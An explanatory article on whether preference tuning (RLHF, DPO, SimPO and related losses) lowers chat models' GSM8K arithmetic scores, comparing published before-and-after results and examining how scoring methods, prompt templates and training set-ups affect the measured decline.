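# Why arithmetic and reasoning can decline when chat models are tuned on preference data

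## What preference tuning is and how arithmetic and reasoning are tested

Preference tuning is the stage of training in which a language model learns to favour the answers that people, or a second model acting as judge, prefer. It uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Most chat models go through this stage, and it shapes much of their style, including their politeness, layout and reply length. It also changes the weights (the network's adjustable numbers) that the model uses for arithmetic. Scores on arithmetic and multi-step reasoning sometimes fall after preference tuning, but they can also rise or stay the same. Interpreting those scores requires knowing what the training rewards and how the tests are graded.

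### From pretraining to preference tuning

A chat model is first pretrained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. The pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions, because a question in text is often followed by another question, as in a list. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people then write example answers, and training raises the probability of those answers. Preference tuning usually follows SFT.

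*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the best-known early account of the whole sequence, describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. The SFT stage used some 13,000 prompts with example answers. For another set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine model answers each, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. OpenAI trained a reward model on these pairs to predict which answer a contractor would prefer, then used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to make the chat model produce answers that the reward model scored highly. For the largest model, this last stage changed behaviour thoroughly but took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for pretraining.

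Training pipelines have since grown longer. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes SFT followed by one or more preference or reward stages and then successive updates to the deployed model, where each round may erode what an earlier one established. One of the newer stages is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer and the reward depends on whether it is correct, rather than on whether it is preferred, as in preference tuning.

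### What a preference label records

A bakery fills 14 trays with 12 rolls each and has 29 rolls left over. How many rolls did it bake? One answer to this word problem is "Great question! Let's work through it together. Fourteen trays of 12 rolls make 158 rolls, and adding the 29 left over gives 187. Happy baking!" Another is "14 × 12 = 168. 168 + 29 = 197."

The terse answer is right. The friendly one gives the product as 158 instead of 168, and the rest follows correctly from that error. A labeller who does the multiplication will choose the terse answer, but one who reads for tone and clarity, with other comparisons waiting, may well choose the friendly one. If so, the pair enters the dataset with the wrong answer marked as chosen and no record of the reason.

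Early accounts of the method describe conditions in which this could easily happen. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and most pairs were judged by only one contractor to save money. When the criteria conflicted, labellers put helpfulness to the user first in the training data and prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. The instructions also told them to reward epistemic humility, and OpenAI's researchers suspected that this was why the tuned model sometimes hedged on simple questions with one clear answer. The reward model added more noise because it correctly predicted only about 72% of the choices made by the labellers who had produced its training data. The prompts also seem to have included little arithmetic, since the published breakdown has categories such as generation, brainstorming,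 chat and rewriting, but none for mathematics.

Raters can also miss differences in ability. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, collected about 6,000 head-to-head comparisons between Anthropic's models. Ratings rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters but barely changed between 13 and 52 billion. The researchers did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable. They attributed the plateau to the raters having only simple instructions and an implicit incentive to finish quickly.

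The same paper separates tasks whose answers vary in quality, such as summaries, from tasks with two possible labels, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Learning from comparisons clearly beat imitation on the graded tasks but did little better on the two-label ones. The paper did not test arithmetic, but sums belong in the second group because an answer is either right or wrong. These practices date from 2021 and 2022, and many developers now use a judge model instead of a person. A judge model can make the same mistake if it does not check the multiplication.

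### The reward model, the KL penalty and DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the mathematics of both common methods in one notation. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the chosen ("winning") answer, $y_l$ for the rejected ("losing") one and $D$ for the dataset. The reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$, a network with parameters $\phi$, gives each answer a single number. Training minimises the loss

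$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the pairs, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The difference inside the brackets is the chosen answer's lead. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard description of paired comparisons, $\sigma$ of that lead is the probability that a person picks the chosen answer. Suppose a labeller chose the friendly bakery answer, and the reward model scores it 1.2 and the terse one 0.4. The lead is 0.8, the probability 0.69 and the loss 0.37. Training lowers the loss by widening the lead, so the wrong number, 187, gains reward along with the friendly tone. The correct number, 197, enters the formula only as part of the rejected answer.

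Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model itself. Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \big[R(\theta)-\beta\,K(\theta)\big].$$

The first term, $R(\theta)$, is the average reward $r_\phi(x,y)$ of the answers that the model generates for prompts in $D$. The second is the KL penalty, which compares the tuned model with the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before preference tuning. $K(\theta)$ is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the tuned model's own answers to those prompts. It is zero when both models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty counts against the reward. At $\beta=0.1$, an answer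 that the tuned model gives four times as often as the reference model loses about 0.14 points of reward.

Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is meant to keep the model producing the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies. The penalty protects arithmetic indirectly at best. It is averaged over the prompts in $D$, so if hardly any of them contain a sum, a change in how the model does sums hardly affects the penalty.

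Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. The derivation starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the reward-model loss, with the model in training in place of the ideal one, leaves

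$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Each fraction measures how far tuning has raised or lowered an answer's probability relative to the reference model. At the first step both fractions equal 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training doubles the chosen answer's probability and halves the rejected one's, the loss at $\beta=0.1$ falls to about 0.63. Each update pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected one's down, most strongly on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. The loss depends only on the gap between the two terms, not on the level of either. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that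 the loss has no separate term for the KL constraint, which acts only implicitly through $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

### How GSM8K is run

GSM8K is the usual test of grade-school arithmetic posed as word problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with 8,500 human-written problems, each requiring two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The training set has 7,500 problems and the test set about 1,300, so one percentage point on the test is about 13 problems. In a typical problem, reproduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The written solution halves 48 to get 24, then adds 48 and 24 to get 72.

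The tester usually puts a few solved problems in the prompt before the new one. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote eight examples by hand, each showing its steps and ending with a sentence such as "The answer is 11." The model continues in the same pattern. A program then extracts the final number and compares it with the stored answer. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes this format, with examples typically drawn from GSM8K's training set, and a version without examples that adds "Let's think step by step."

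Writing out the steps helps models reach the right answer. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model of 6 billion parameters to give the final answer directly, its score dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%. Wei and colleagues found that examples with steps more than doubled the GSM8K scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models, compared with examples that gave only the answer. They also tried replacing the steps with a row of dots and placing the steps after the answer, but neither did much better than no steps. A GSM8K score therefore depends partly on how fully a model writes out its work, and training that changes this can change the score even if the model's ability to multiply stays the same.

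Scoring only the final number is easy and objective but coarse. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong solutions by LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter Google model, and judged 46% of them almost correct, with only a calculation slip, a misplaced symbol or one missing step. The rest had major errors of understanding or coherence. Of 50 solutions with the right number, two had reached it by coincidence. The friendly bakery answer would score zero, the same as gibberish. A correct solution would also score zero if the scoring program failed to find its final number, which is one reason a lower score doesn't always mean the model has lost a skill.

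Harder tests work on the same principle. MATH is a collection of competition problems that Cobbe and colleagues called significantly more complex than those in their own GSM8K. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong secondary-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Researchers turned to these tests as GSM8K became too easy. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues estimated, by what they called a naive extrapolation, that a model would need $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K through fine-tuning alone. Two years later *TinyGSM* (2023) aimed to pass 80% with small models. Training on its synthetic problems raised a model of 1.3 billion parameters from 44.6% to 68.2%, before a second model was added to check the solutions. Current frontier models solve nearly all of GSM8K, and up to 2% of its problems are faulty by the original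 estimate, so scores have almost no room to rise. The test is now used mainly for small open models, which are also the ones on which outside researchers can afford to repeat the tuning.

### Alignment tax and catastrophic forgetting

An alignment tax is the capability a model loses when developers train it to behave as people want. Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Askell and colleagues used it in 2021 for the worry that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones. The next year, Ouyang and colleagues applied it to a measured loss. After reinforcement learning, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and translation. Mixing pretraining text into the updates greatly reduced this loss. GSM8K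 was not among the tests they named.

Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT team, later defined the idea simply in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. If the unaligned model performs at level $Z$ on some capability and the aligned model performs at $Z'<Z$, there is a performance tax on that capability. Leike distinguishes this tax from the cost of developing the alignment method and from the delay before release. He also allows for a negative tax, since tuning sometimes raises a score.

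Catastrophic forgetting was known before preference tuning and is not specific to alignment. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) credit the term to work from 1989 onwards. They explain that when a network has learned task A and then trains only on task B, it changes the weights that A needs, because B's loss does not measure performance on A. If the data for both tasks are interleaved, the network can learn weights that work for both, and the forgetting does not occur. According to *CapTrack* (2026), most studies of forgetting in language models have tested a narrow range of abilities, chiefly stored knowledge.

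The alignment tax is a difference between two scores, and forgetting is only one possible cause. Either can occur without the other. When Askell and colleagues placed a long prompt of model conversations before their coding tests, the smaller models did significantly worse, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. The smaller models showed an alignment tax but had forgotten nothing, because their weights had not changed. Forgetting can also occur without an alignment tax, for example when a model gets worse at French after being fine-tuned on legal contracts.

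The term "alignment tax" is also used more loosely. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, list the alignment tax of reinforcement learning as a form of forgetting, which they measure by counting the questions a model answered correctly before a training stage and incorrectly after it. This count shows losses that an average hides. If a model fails 100 GSM8K problems it used to solve and solves 100 it used to fail, its score doesn't change and the tax is zero, but the count of forgotten problems is 100. They acknowledge that even this count may reflect a failure to bring out knowledge the model still has.

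## Benchmark scores before and after preference tuning

The most direct way to look for an alignment tax is to run the same tests on a model before and after preference tuning. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) made 36 such comparisons by applying nine preference losses, their own new one (also called SimPO) and eight existing ones, to two versions each of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Both models are small and old by now, but later studies have tuned them on the same data, so the results can be compared.

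### Thirty-six comparisons

For the two "Base" models, the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained network on UltraChat, a public set of 200,000 chat dialogues. They then tuned it on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 prompts with answers from various models and preferences supplied by GPT-4. The two "Instruct" models are the chat versions that Mistral AI and Meta released. The researchers had each Instruct model answer every UltraFeedback prompt five times, and PairRM, a small judge model, scored the answers. They used the best answer as the chosen one and the worst as the rejected one. Neither company disclosed its full training procedure, so the Instruct models may already have been through preference tuning. If so, the comparison measures the effect of a further round.

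The nine losses all reward a lead of the chosen answer over the rejected one, but they define the lead differently. IPO gives the gap a fixed target size where DPO keeps rewarding a wider one. R-DPO is DPO with a correction for length. KTO does without pairs and learns from single answers marked good or bad. SimPO drops the reference model and compares the average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right].$$

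Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen answer must outscore the rejected one. The remaining four losses, RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO, add a likelihood term, which directly rewards a high probability for the chosen answer. CPO, for example, removes the reference model from the DPO loss and subtracts $\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the term. The GSM8K scores below are percentages, measured with five worked examples in the prompt.

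| Loss | Likelihood term | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | – | 28.13 | 40.49 | 46.32 | 68.69 |
| DPO | no | 21.76 | 40.33 | 38.67 | 49.81 |
| IPO | no | 27.14 | 39.42 | 22.67 | 58.23 |
| KTO | no | 38.51 | 38.82 | 38.97 | 57.01 |
| R-DPO | no | 18.12 | 37.00 | 39.27 | 43.90 |
| SimPO | no | 22.21 | 35.25 | 31.54 | 50.72 |
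| RRHF | yes | 4.78 | 37.76 | 44.28 | 66.11 |
| SLiC-HF | yes | 33.74 | 39.65 | 48.82 | 66.57 |
| CPO | yes | 33.06 | 38.74 | 46.93 | 67.40 |
| ORPO | yes | 42.15 | 36.85 | 50.04 | 64.59 |

The score fell in 29 of the 36 cases. DPO, the most familiar of these losses, lowered Llama-3-Instruct's score from 68.69 to 49.81 and Llama-3-Base's from 46.32 to 38.67. Other benchmarks did not show the same decline. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, changed by at most 1.5 points on three of the four models. Scores on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, rose in 33 cases. Scores on ARC (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage) generally rose too.

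The declines are therefore hard to see in an average over all six benchmarks. DPO lowered the average for Llama-3-Instruct by only about one point, from 66.89 to 65.86. It raised the average for Llama-3-Base, even though that model's GSM8K score dropped by almost eight points.

The contrast is real, but it does not show that tuning affected arithmetic in particular, because GSM8K is the only one of the six benchmarks in which the model has to write out a solution. In the other five, it picks from answers supplied by the test. The rise on TruthfulQA is also weaker evidence of improvement than it appears, because UltraFeedback drew some of its prompts from TruthfulQA. Meng and colleagues suspected that prompts resembling the test questions explained several of the gains.

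### How large a change has to be

GSM8K has only about 1,300 test questions, so some of the movement in the table is due to chance. If a model's true success rate is $p$ and the test has $n$ questions, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a score near 69%, that is $\sqrt{0.69\times0.31/1300}$, or about 1.3 points. If the errors in the before and after scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is a little under 2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation only for changes larger than roughly 3.5 to 4 points.

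DPO lowered Mistral-Instruct's score from 40.49 to 40.33, a difference of two questions, which is noise. It changed Llama-3-Instruct's score by about 250 questions, or ten standard errors. By the same test, the whole table has 16 clear falls, four clear rises and 16 changes too small to distinguish from noise. Eleven of the clear falls are on the two Llama models. All four clear rises are on Mistral-Base, under KTO, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO.

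This calculation could overstate or understate the uncertainty. Both models answer the same questions, which usually makes the difference between their scores more reliable than the formula implies. But all nine runs from a starting model are compared with the same "before" score. Every loss function lowered Mistral-Instruct's score, though only SimPO lowered it clearly, and if the starting score of 40.49 was slightly high by chance, all nine runs would look like declines. The formula also omits variation between training runs, since tuning again with the pairs in another order could produce a somewhat different model.

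### Losses with and without a likelihood term

The strongest pattern in the table is that scores fell more often and further when the loss function had no likelihood term. Scores fell in 19 of 20 cases without the term, by a median of 7.2 points, and in 10 of 16 cases with it, where the median change was a drop of 1.5 points. On the two Llama models, every loss function without the term lowered the score by at least 7.1 points, and none with the term lowered it by more than 4.1.

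Meng and colleagues wrote that almost every method except ORPO caused consistent drops in at least one setting. They attributed ORPO's resilience to its likelihood term, which keeps the chosen answer probable in absolute terms as well as more probable than the rejected one. Their scores fit that summary poorly. ORPO raised both Base models' scores, Mistral-Base's by 14 points, but lowered Mistral-Instruct's by 3.6 and Llama-3-Instruct's by 4.1. The Mistral-Instruct loss is borderline, and the Llama-3-Instruct loss is probably real. SLiC-HF and CPO came closer to preserving arithmetic scores, with no loss larger than 2.1 points on any model.

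A likelihood term does not guarantee that a model keeps its arithmetic ability. RRHF includes one, yet Mistral-Base's arithmetic score fell from 28.13 to 4.78 after RRHF tuning, the lowest score in the table. The model also lost six points on ARC and nearly three on MMLU, although its chat score improved.

The likelihood term may only seem to help, because the losses that include it changed the model's chat behaviour less. The main chat test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers to 805 prompts with its own. The score is a win rate, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. Llama-3-Instruct scored 26.0% before tuning, between 26.9% and 31.3% after tuning with the four losses that have a likelihood term, and between 33.1% and 44.7% with the five that don't. If arithmetic declines roughly in proportion to how much tuning changes a model, a loss that changes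 the model very little will seem to protect arithmetic whatever terms it contains.

A second round of experiments by Meng and colleagues helps a little to separate these explanations. They again started from Llama-3-Instruct but used a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, instead of PairRM to choose the pairs. Most scores fell less than before. DPO ended at 54.51 instead of 49.81, and KTO at 66.41 instead of 57.01. RRHF did worse with ArmoRM, ending at 58.68 instead of 66.11, which contradicts the paper's remark that losses with this component maintained performance in mathematics.

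In this second round, KTO, which has no likelihood term, and CPO, which has one, reached the same chat score, 34.1. Their GSM8K scores were 66.41 and 67.78, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits the idea that distance matters more than the likelihood term. But RRHF and ORPO, which both have the term, also had almost equal chat scores, 37.9 and 38.1, and their GSM8K scores were eight points apart. Distance, at least as measured by a chat test, therefore cannot be the whole explanation either.

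The researchers came closest to a controlled test when they added a likelihood term to SimPO itself. On the ArmoRM pairs, GSM8K rose from 55.65 to 64.06, recovering more than half of the drop from the original 68.69, while the chat win rate fell from 53.7 to 41.4. The term appears to preserve arithmetic, but on this model it also removed a large share of the chat improvement that the tuning was meant to produce. The researchers tested only one model and one dataset, and they did not report what a gentler version of plain SimPO, stopped at the same 41.4 win rate, would have scored on GSM8K.

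### Studies that found little or no loss

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) tuned Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback after the usual UltraChat stage, much as in the Mistral-Base experiments above. GSM8K scores rose with every loss they tried, from 26.76 to 27.89 with CPO, 30.62 with DPO, 31.31 with IPO and 34.72 with KTO. Only the CPO gain is small enough to be due to chance. KTO also raised the score by ten points in Meng and colleagues' Mistral-Base experiments. The two studies contradict each other on DPO, which lowered the score by 6.4 points for Meng and colleagues and raised it by 3.9 for Saeidi, Verma and colleagues.

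Two further experiments in the same paper are harder to use as evidence on preference tuning because neither compares the tuned models with the model they started from. In the first, Saeidi and colleagues skipped the supervised stage and applied the preference losses directly to the pretrained model. DPO scored 36.01, KTO 42.15 and IPO 19.86, against 26.76 for the supervised model. The higher DPO and KTO scores may mean that supervised tuning on UltraChat had weakened the model's arithmetic. In the second, they started from Mistral-Instruct. DPO scored 33.58 and the other three losses about 38, against 37.68 for the baseline, which was Mistral-Instruct after extra supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat. The preference-tuned models had not been through that stage, so the figures compare two kinds of further training.

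In *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained two models with the same method, SynPO, and scores fell for one and rose for the other. The model first learns to write new prompts and improve its own replies from 18,000 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo answers. It then produces 50,000 prompts in each round. The improved reply becomes the chosen answer, and the original model's reply becomes the rejected one. A scoring model discards pairs whose replies are too close, and training uses the SimPO loss.

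Over four rounds, Mistral's GSM8K score went from 34.72 to 36.39, 27.35, 25.26 and 31.08. Llama 3's rose from 51.93 to 56.10 in the first round and stayed within a point of that. Dong and colleagues thought the difference probably came from the scoring models. They had filtered the Llama pairs with ArmoRM and the Mistral pairs with the much smaller PairRM, and they believed ArmoRM was better at keeping wrong answers out. This is plausible, and it fits with Meng and colleagues' finding that scores fell less under most loss functions when they replaced PairRM with ArmoRM. But even then, no loss function raised the model above its starting score. And since Dong and colleagues changed the model and the filter together, we can't tell from their results which of the two mattered.

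They also trained both models with the SimPO loss on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs, and GSM8K scores fell from 34.72 to 32.83 on Mistral and from 51.93 to 45.72 on Llama 3. Only the Llama 3 drop is larger than chance would explain. The same loss apparently helped Llama 3 when used with SynPO's pairs, whose chosen answers come from a model trained to imitate GPT-4 Turbo. Those answers may have taught some arithmetic as well as style.

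The most recent comparison conflicts most sharply with the first. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) followed the published SimPO training set-up with Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model. Their method adjusts DPO's $\beta$ during training. A pair contributes less to DPO training as the chosen answer's lead grows, so LSC-DPO lowers $\beta$ when the average scaled lead exceeds a target and raises it when the lead is too small. They tested the untuned models and the models trained with LSC-DPO and ten other losses on the same six benchmarks.

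| Loss | Likelihood term | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | – | 49.20 | 82.18 |
| DPO | no | 54.97 | 84.46 |
| IPO | no | 54.36 | 84.15 |
| KTO | no | 53.37 | 84.99 |
| R-DPO | no | 39.58 | 84.23 |
| SimPO | no | 52.54 | 84.84 |
| LSC-DPO | no | 53.98 | 84.53 |
| SLiC-HF | yes | 46.47 | 79.98 |
| CPO | yes | 48.22 | 83.55 |
| ORPO | yes | 44.35 | 67.48 |

Two other variants that adjust $\beta$, β-DPO and ε-DPO, also gained on both models. Overall, GSM8K rose in 16 of 22 cases. The results reverse the earlier pattern for the likelihood term, since five of the six drops came from loss functions that include the term. The sixth was R-DPO on Llama. On Qwen3, all the gains are small enough to be chance, and the only clear change is ORPO's drop of almost 15 points. On Llama, most of the gains without the term are unlikely to be chance, including DPO's 5.8 points.

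Qu and colleagues took these scores as a sign that LSC-DPO improved chat without harming mathematics. That is fair, but plain DPO scored about the same, so the result is not particular to LSC-DPO. ORPO scored poorly, but it may have been badly set up for Llama, where its chat win rate also fell, from 6.8 before tuning to 6.4. Qu and colleagues used the same learning rate in all their experiments, which would have put a loss that needed a different one at a disadvantage. Meng and colleagues had searched four learning rates separately for each loss.

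### One recipe, three results

Three of these groups trained Llama-3-8B with the SimPO loss on UltraFeedback pairs, after it had been fine-tuned on UltraChat. The last column gives the tuned model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate.

| Study | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | Change | Chat win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | 46.32 | 31.54 | −14.78 | 22.0 |
| Dong and colleagues | 51.93 | 45.72 | −6.21 | 22.0 |
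| Qu and colleagues | 49.20 | 52.54 | +3.34 | 19.7 |

The three papers report very similar chat scores, but they disagree on whether tuning raises or lowers arithmetic scores. The highest and lowest arithmetic scores after tuning differ by 21 points, which is more than the loss any of the papers found.

Part of the disagreement must come from how the groups ran the test. Dong and colleagues started from a fine-tuned Llama released by Meng and colleagues, the Princeton group behind SimPO. They measured its GSM8K score at 51.93, while Meng and colleagues reported 46.32. For the preference-tuned model, the two groups' scores on the other five benchmarks are within about 1.5 points of each other, and their TruthfulQA scores differ by only 0.01, so they were probably testing the same weights. If so, the 14-point gap between their GSM8K scores for that model comes entirely from differences in how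 they ran the benchmark.

Scores for the same Mistral model also differed between laboratories. Dong and colleagues and Saeidi and colleagues both began with zephyr-sft-full, a public checkpoint of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on UltraChat. It scored 34.72 for the first group and 26.76 for the second. Saeidi and colleagues' best tuned model, trained with KTO, happened to score 34.72 too, so KTO's improvement in their study was as large as the gap between the two groups' measurements of the untuned model. Meng and colleagues gave a mismatch in chat templates, the fixed markers that a chat model expects around each message, as one possible reason for the declines they saw. Comparing scores before and after tuning within one study is safer than comparing across laboratories, because the same team runs both tests in the same way, but tuning can still affect the comparison by changing how a model responds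 to a particular format.

Qu and colleagues report that they also ran the released SimPO checkpoints through their own tests and obtained "highly similar results". This could have settled part of the question, but they give no scores and do not say what the results were similar to. If the old checkpoints scored like the newly trained ones, the original falls came largely from the way Meng and colleagues ran the test, not from a loss of ability. If they scored as Meng and colleagues had reported, the testing was sound, the original models did lose ability, and something in the new training prevented the same loss.

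The gains in chat are also open to dispute. Qu and colleagues retested the released Llama-3-Base checkpoints on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 demanding prompts, using GPT-4.1 as judge because OpenAI had withdrawn the original judge model. In the SimPO paper, DPO had raised the win rate from 3.3% to 15.9%. With the new judge, the untuned model won 26.4% of its comparisons and the DPO model won 16.3%. All eight tuned models they retested did worse than the untuned model.

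Even when one group did all the testing, its comparisons change several things at once. In the SimPO experiments, the Base and Instruct models differ in their earlier training, their learning rates and their preference pairs, which came from the Instruct models' own answers but from other models' answers for the Base models. With the SimPO objective, Mistral-Base was trained at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ and dropped 5.9 points on GSM8K, Mistral-Instruct at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and dropped 5.2, Llama-3-Base at 6 × 10⁻⁷ and dropped 14.8, and Llama-3-Instruct at 10⁻⁶ and dropped 18.0. The Llama models had both the higher learning rates and the larger drops, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of learning rate from that of model family. Meng and colleagues acknowledged that a pattern was hard to identify for reasons of this kind and called for a more rigorous study.

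The studies also differ in batch size. Saeidi and colleagues updated the model after every eight pairs and Meng and colleagues after every 128, so one pass through UltraFeedback took nearly 8,000 updates in the first study and fewer than 500 in the second. The model with more updates improved, so the number of updates alone doesn't explain the losses. However, a strong pull towards the reference model ($\beta=0.1$) may have offset the effect of the extra updates.

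Most of these experiments lack a control in which the same model gets the same amount of further training on the chosen answers alone. Without one, a drop in scores after preference tuning could be an effect of any further training on chat data. The closest to such a control is the extra supervised fine-tuning that Saeidi and colleagues gave Mistral-Instruct, although it used UltraChat dialogues instead of the chosen answers. The model then scored 37.68 on GSM8K, whereas Meng and colleagues had measured the released version at 40.49. The difference is less than three points, and the two groups may not have run GSM8K in the same way.

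## Whether the skill is lost or only measured differently

A model can score lower on GSM8K after preference tuning for three reasons. It may no longer be able to do the calculation. It may still be able to, but tuning has made it respond in ways that interfere, such as answering in one sentence without working through the steps. Or it may reach the right answer but write it in a form that the scoring program cannot read. The model has lost arithmetic skill only in the first case. A different prompt might fix the second problem, and a person reading the answers would mark them correct in the third.

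### Strict and flexible scoring

The stored solutions in GSM8K end with four hash marks and the final number, and the worked examples in the prompt normally end the same way. The Language Model Evaluation Harness, an open-source program used for many published GSM8K scores, can extract the model's number in two ways. Strict matching accepts only a number that follows the hash marks, while flexible extraction takes the last number in the answer. The table shows the results of both methods for possible answers to the bakery problem, in which 14 trays of 12 rolls and another 29 rolls make 197.

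| Answer | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| 14 × 12 = 158. 158 + 29 = 187. #### 187 | 187, wrong | 187, wrong |
| You baked about 190 rolls. What a busy day! | nothing found, wrong | 190, wrong |
| 14 × 12 = 168, and 29 more makes 197 rolls. Happy baking! | nothing found, wrong | 197, right |
| 14 × 12 = 168, and 29 more makes 197 rolls, enough for 16 boxes of 12! | nothing found, wrong | 12, wrong |

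The answer of 187 contains a multiplication error. The answer of 190 is a guess, and the model might well have reached 197 if the prompt had required it to work in steps. The last two answers are correct, but strict matching rejects both and flexible extraction accepts only one. A flexible score far above the strict score is therefore a sign of correct answers in the wrong format. Neither method can distinguish the multiplication error from the guess, because both answers contain a wrong number. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change the prompt and see whether the right number appears.

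Tuned models do write answers like these. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a DPO-tuned Llama-3-Instruct's reply to a chat prompt about how long it would take to walk around the world. The reply opens with "What an exciting question!", works through the distance and the speed, arrives at about 11 months and closes with a list of caveats. The last number in it is the walking speed, 5 km/h, so flexible extraction would return 5. The reply also contains an arithmetic error, converting 8,015 hours into 334.8 days instead of 334.0, so one answer can have both an arithmetic problem and a format problem.

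The format of the prompt can also lower scores. Preference tuning normally uses the model's chat template, the markers around each message, but a benchmark may present five solved problems as plain text or wrap them in the wrong markers. The tuned and untuned models receive the same faulty prompt, so the mismatch lowers the tuned model's score relative to the untuned model's only if tuning has made the model more dependent on the template. Meng and colleagues suspected such a mismatch but did not report scores for the same models with and without the template. One later version of the Llama 3 tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, occasionally inserted the start-of-text marker twice when run with the inference program vLLM, and even this small error can change a model's scores.

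### The DPO drop in a second laboratory

Liu and colleagues tested several of the same losses as Meng and colleagues, on much the same data. Their loss, FocalPO, multiplies each pair's DPO loss by $p^{\gamma}$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct ranking and $\gamma$ is 0.05. This gives less weight to pairs that the model ranks badly wrong.

The earlier result held up on Mistral-Base. Liu and colleagues found that DPO lowered the GSM8K score by 7.0 points, from 38.8 to 31.8, where Meng and colleagues had measured a drop of 6.4, from 28.13 to 21.76. SimPO also lowered the score in both studies, and KTO and ORPO raised it in both, although Liu and colleagues took their KTO and ORPO models from other groups' releases. Because the drop from DPO was nearly the same even though the two groups' scores were about ten points apart before and after tuning, it is unlikely to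 come from one laboratory's scoring program alone. It could still come from a habit that lowers the model's score under both tests.

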